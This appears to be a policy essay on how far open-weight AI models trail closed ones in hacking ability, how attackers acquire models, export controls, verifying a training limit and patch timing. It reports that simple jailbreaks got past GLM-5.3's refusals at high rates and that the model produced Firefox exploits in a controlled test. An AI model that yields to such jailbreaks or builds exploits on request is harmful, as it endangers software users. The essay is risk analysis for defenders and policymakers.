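Epoch AI's October estimate is close to AISI's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, which is between the scores Mantell and Stewart (2026) list in *The Epoch Brief* for GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

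The estimate of 6 to 7 months appears to count from March and April to October, when the estimate was made, whereas AISI counts from one release to the next. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so AISI's method would give a gap of about 4 to 6 months. The two estimates therefore agree more closely than they first appear to.

Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on its general index since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three. But *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so private tests probably better predict how a model will do on new tasks.

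Developers can also concentrate on one skill. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reports that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February on hacking but only an older one, from December, on overall ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. An estimate based on overall ability would miss the effect of that training.

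| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking, between releases | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking, between releases | 4 |
| CAISI, July | General ability, between releases | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking, counted back from October | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on private tests | 8–10 |
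| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on public tests | 4–6 |

### How attackers get a strong model without training one

The simplest way for attackers to get hacking ability is to download a model. Z.ai first gave access to GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its controls. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, though Baptista and Chen report the objection that these are harder to enforce on a downloaded copy. In response to the restrictions on Mythos, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers need these AI tools as much as large companies do.

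The refusals that Z.ai trained into GLM-5.3 were also weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past these refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had found something similar in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

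A downloaded model also lets criminals work in private. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers this privacy more important than the greater skill of a model that its developer guards. He argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a moderately skilled agent that helps with many tasks could transform it. If he is right, Google DeepMind's search for the costliest stage of an attack would underestimate how much open-weight models help criminals.

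Criminals can also buy access to closed models from the illegal resellers that the NCSC has described. A reseller might open accounts under false names or use stolen keys, then charge others to use them. The developer can still see and block the requests, but when it closes an account, the customers move to another. Resale gives attackers the newest public models without delay, so the six-month head start applies only to models that the developer restricts more tightly than its ordinary products.

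Theft of the weights removes even that head start. A spy who copies an unreleased model may have it before any outside defender does.

Distillation is slower, and mostly companies do it. A developer first has to collect a stronger model's answers to many questions or tasks. Training on those answers then gives its own model much of the stronger model's skill without repeating the research behind it. Criminals benefit later, when the developer publishes the weights.

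On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the Americans, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that some researchers suspected that GLM-5.2 was a distilled copy of two American models.

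Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their head start a good deal by detecting and blocking distillation, without slowing any training. But if distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese developers would stay fairly close behind even without training on American models' answers.

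### Chip export controls

The US controls on AI chips limit who can train large models but don't cap a model's size. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. The controls explain only part of that difference, because American companies also spend far more. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, told Axios in June that China lacked the leading chips and the data to develop a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

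Events since then suggest that he overstated the obstacle. A sevenfold disadvantage in compute causes a shorter delay than one might expect. Suppose a Chinese developer has the same methods as an American one but about a seventh of the compute. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply its effect by another three to ten, effective compute grows 12- to 40-fold a year. The Chinese developer would then be between log 7.2 / log 40 and log 7.2 / log 12 of a year behind, or roughly 6 to 10 months. This is near the measured gaps, though the match may be luck, since a country's total compute doesn't determine the size of any one company's largest training run.

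The controls may therefore be giving defenders several months, but they have not kept criminals from getting strong models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, without a licence. Seventeen months later Z.ai released what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. Once a model is public, the controls do little to stop a gang from using it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the gang can rent them.

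Supporters of the controls have used cyberattacks as an argument, though seldom as the main one. When the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips in January 2025, it listed "powerful offensive cyber operations" alongside weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A CNAS study of AI and cyberattacks recommended more money for the agency that enforces the controls. The Biden administration and CNAS both cited what AI might do for attackers, but neither estimated how many attacks the controls had prevented. Such an estimate would still be hard to make, because reports of cases since then rarely include where the attacker's model came from.

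### What a limit can postpone

A limit cannot withdraw an ability that is already public. The newsletter Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. This was true of the models people could already download, but GLM-5.2, one of them, fell well short of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57.2. The restrictions on Mythos Preview therefore still had a purpose in June, but much less of one by the end of September, when Anthropic itself said that similar models had arrived.

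The same will probably happen to the next ability. A limit could delay it, and how long depends on who obeys the limit. Suppose American developers would reach a new hacking ability in March 2027 and an open-weight model would match it in September. Then suppose the United States stops all progress at the start of January 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers would need about a year to reach the present American level without new American work to draw on. If they needed three more months to reach the new ability and immediately released an open-weight model that had it, attackers would have it in April 2028, seven months later than without the stop.

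So a limit on one country can delay attackers even though others catch up. But the stop also removes defenders' head start, a drawback its supporters seldom mention. Without the stop, trusted defenders could use the new model from March to September 2027 to find flaws before attackers had anything as good. With the stop, they would instead have 15 months to work with existing models, and then the first model with the new ability might be one that anyone could download.

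If existing models can find most of the flaws that matter and organisations just haven't looked, 15 months of ordinary work would help defenders more than six months with a better tool. But if the new model can find flaws that no existing model can, defenders without it would reach April 2028 with those flaws still in place. Project Glasswing is some evidence for the value of early access, since Fasano and colleagues credit its members with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable open-weight model appeared. They don't say how many of those an older model would have missed.

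A stop would also leave the United States with a choice in early 2028, once its lead was gone. It could resume training, which would end the delay, or keep waiting while Chinese companies moved ahead. A limit that both countries observed would avoid that choice and could last longer.

### What American and Chinese inspectors would have to check

Neither government would keep to a shared limit without checking that the other was doing the same. Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Import records would not be enough, because China also makes its own chips, and smugglers and resellers move others without declaring them.

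The count of chips has to be quite accurate. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 13,000 chips working at full capacity, or 1.3 per cent of the chips in a country with a million of them. Dean and Larsen hoped that auditors inside a company could keep their error to 6 per cent. An error of that size across the whole country would leave 60,000 chips uncounted, enough for four such runs at once. If better methods then cut the compute needed for the same ability tenfold, a run would need only 1,300 chips.

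Inspectors would next have to find out what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, and inspectors might detect this from the network traffic without seeing the model. But developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results. Much of that work is running the model, which looks a lot like serving customers.

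Inspectors would also need to know which weights each run started from. Otherwise, a developer could train up to the limit, then continue from the same weights under a new name. Five runs of 10^26 FLOP would then produce a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would have to link each model to its predecessors, perhaps by checking stored copies of the weights against a training log and rerunning small parts of the training. For distilled models, they would also have to find out where the training data came from.

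Each of these checks would bring one country's inspectors close to the other's most valuable models and data centres. A government that fears theft of its model weights has good reason to refuse inspectors who might help steal them. The two sides could use sealed devices that report only totals, but each would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with them.

Intelligence agencies are the biggest obstacle to an agreement meant to reduce hacking, because they are among the best-equipped attackers and both governments would want to exempt them or keep their computers secret. An agreement that covered every company but not these agencies would do little about espionage, but it would still slow the spread of new abilities to criminals, because companies, unlike agencies, publish model weights.

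Verification would be easier if the two countries agreed on a narrower rule. They could require any developer to test a very capable model before publishing its weights, and block publication of the weights that would add most to attackers' abilities. A gang can't use unpublished weights unless someone steals them. Because a breach would be public, nobody would need to inspect a data centre to notice it, though it could not be undone. Z.ai's two-week pause shows that at least one Chinese company sees a reason to test before release.

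### The months gained and the time it takes to patch

A delay protects only organisations that repair flaws before it ends. Recent figures on how long repairs take are scarce. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in VPNs, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. Organisations fully repaired about 54 per cent of them within the year, and those repairs took a median of 32 days.

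Out of 100 such flaws, organisations repaired 27 within about a month and another 27 later in the year, and left 46 at least partly open. A head start of 4 to 7 months is more than enough for the quick group. Some of the slower repairs would need the extra months that a limit might add. The remaining 46 would stay open after any delay now under discussion unless something else changed, such as funding or the rules.

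Fixing a flaw also takes longer than installing the repair, because someone first has to find the flaw, tell the software's maker, write the repair and test it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses the rush of newly disclosed flaws in October, when emergency teams reported strain. He thinks the strain looked like the system working, because more people had joined the repair effort, and he expects the number of disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, a delay of a few months would end while many flaws were still waiting to be repaired.

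Attackers can now sometimes exploit a flaw before users receive the repair. The developers of Firefox, which has more than 200 million users, publish repairs in the browser's public code before the updated version reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied these repairs and produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, before users would have received the update.

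A limit on training would not help Firefox users, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, or hold back the code that reveals the flaw until the update is ready. For this weakness, cutting a few days from the release process would help users more than delaying the next model by a year.

### When a delay would be worth having

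The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose attackers would cause $1 billion of extra damage in their first month with a new model, and that this monthly damage would fall steadily to zero over 12 months as organisations adapted, for a total of $6 billion. If organisations adapt only after the attacks begin, a six-month delay only postpones the $6 billion of damage.

But if organisations spend those six months preparing at half the speed they would under attack, they complete a quarter of the work before the model arrives. The damage then starts at $750 million a month and lasts nine months, for a total of about $3.4 billion, so the delay saves $2.6 billion. A government would have to weigh that saving against whatever benefits to medicine, science and business were lost to the delay, and against any flaws that defenders would have used the new model to find.

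The case for a limit is therefore strongest if testers have good reason to expect the next model to give attackers much more than they can already download. The gap studies record steady improvement, which gives attackers something new every few months, so a delay would have to be renewed each time. The case is also stronger if the countries whose companies publish the best open-weight models take part. A limit that only the United States observed might still delay attackers by some months, but defenders would lose the early access that American models now give them.

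A delay should also be tied to a specific defensive task. Defenders could choose one, such as replacing a weak cipher in payment systems or searching the software that hospitals share for flaws, and estimate how many months it would take. A government could then set the limit for that period and check each month how much of the work was complete. If hospitals had repaired nothing after three months, sending engineers to repair their systems would be better than extending the limit.
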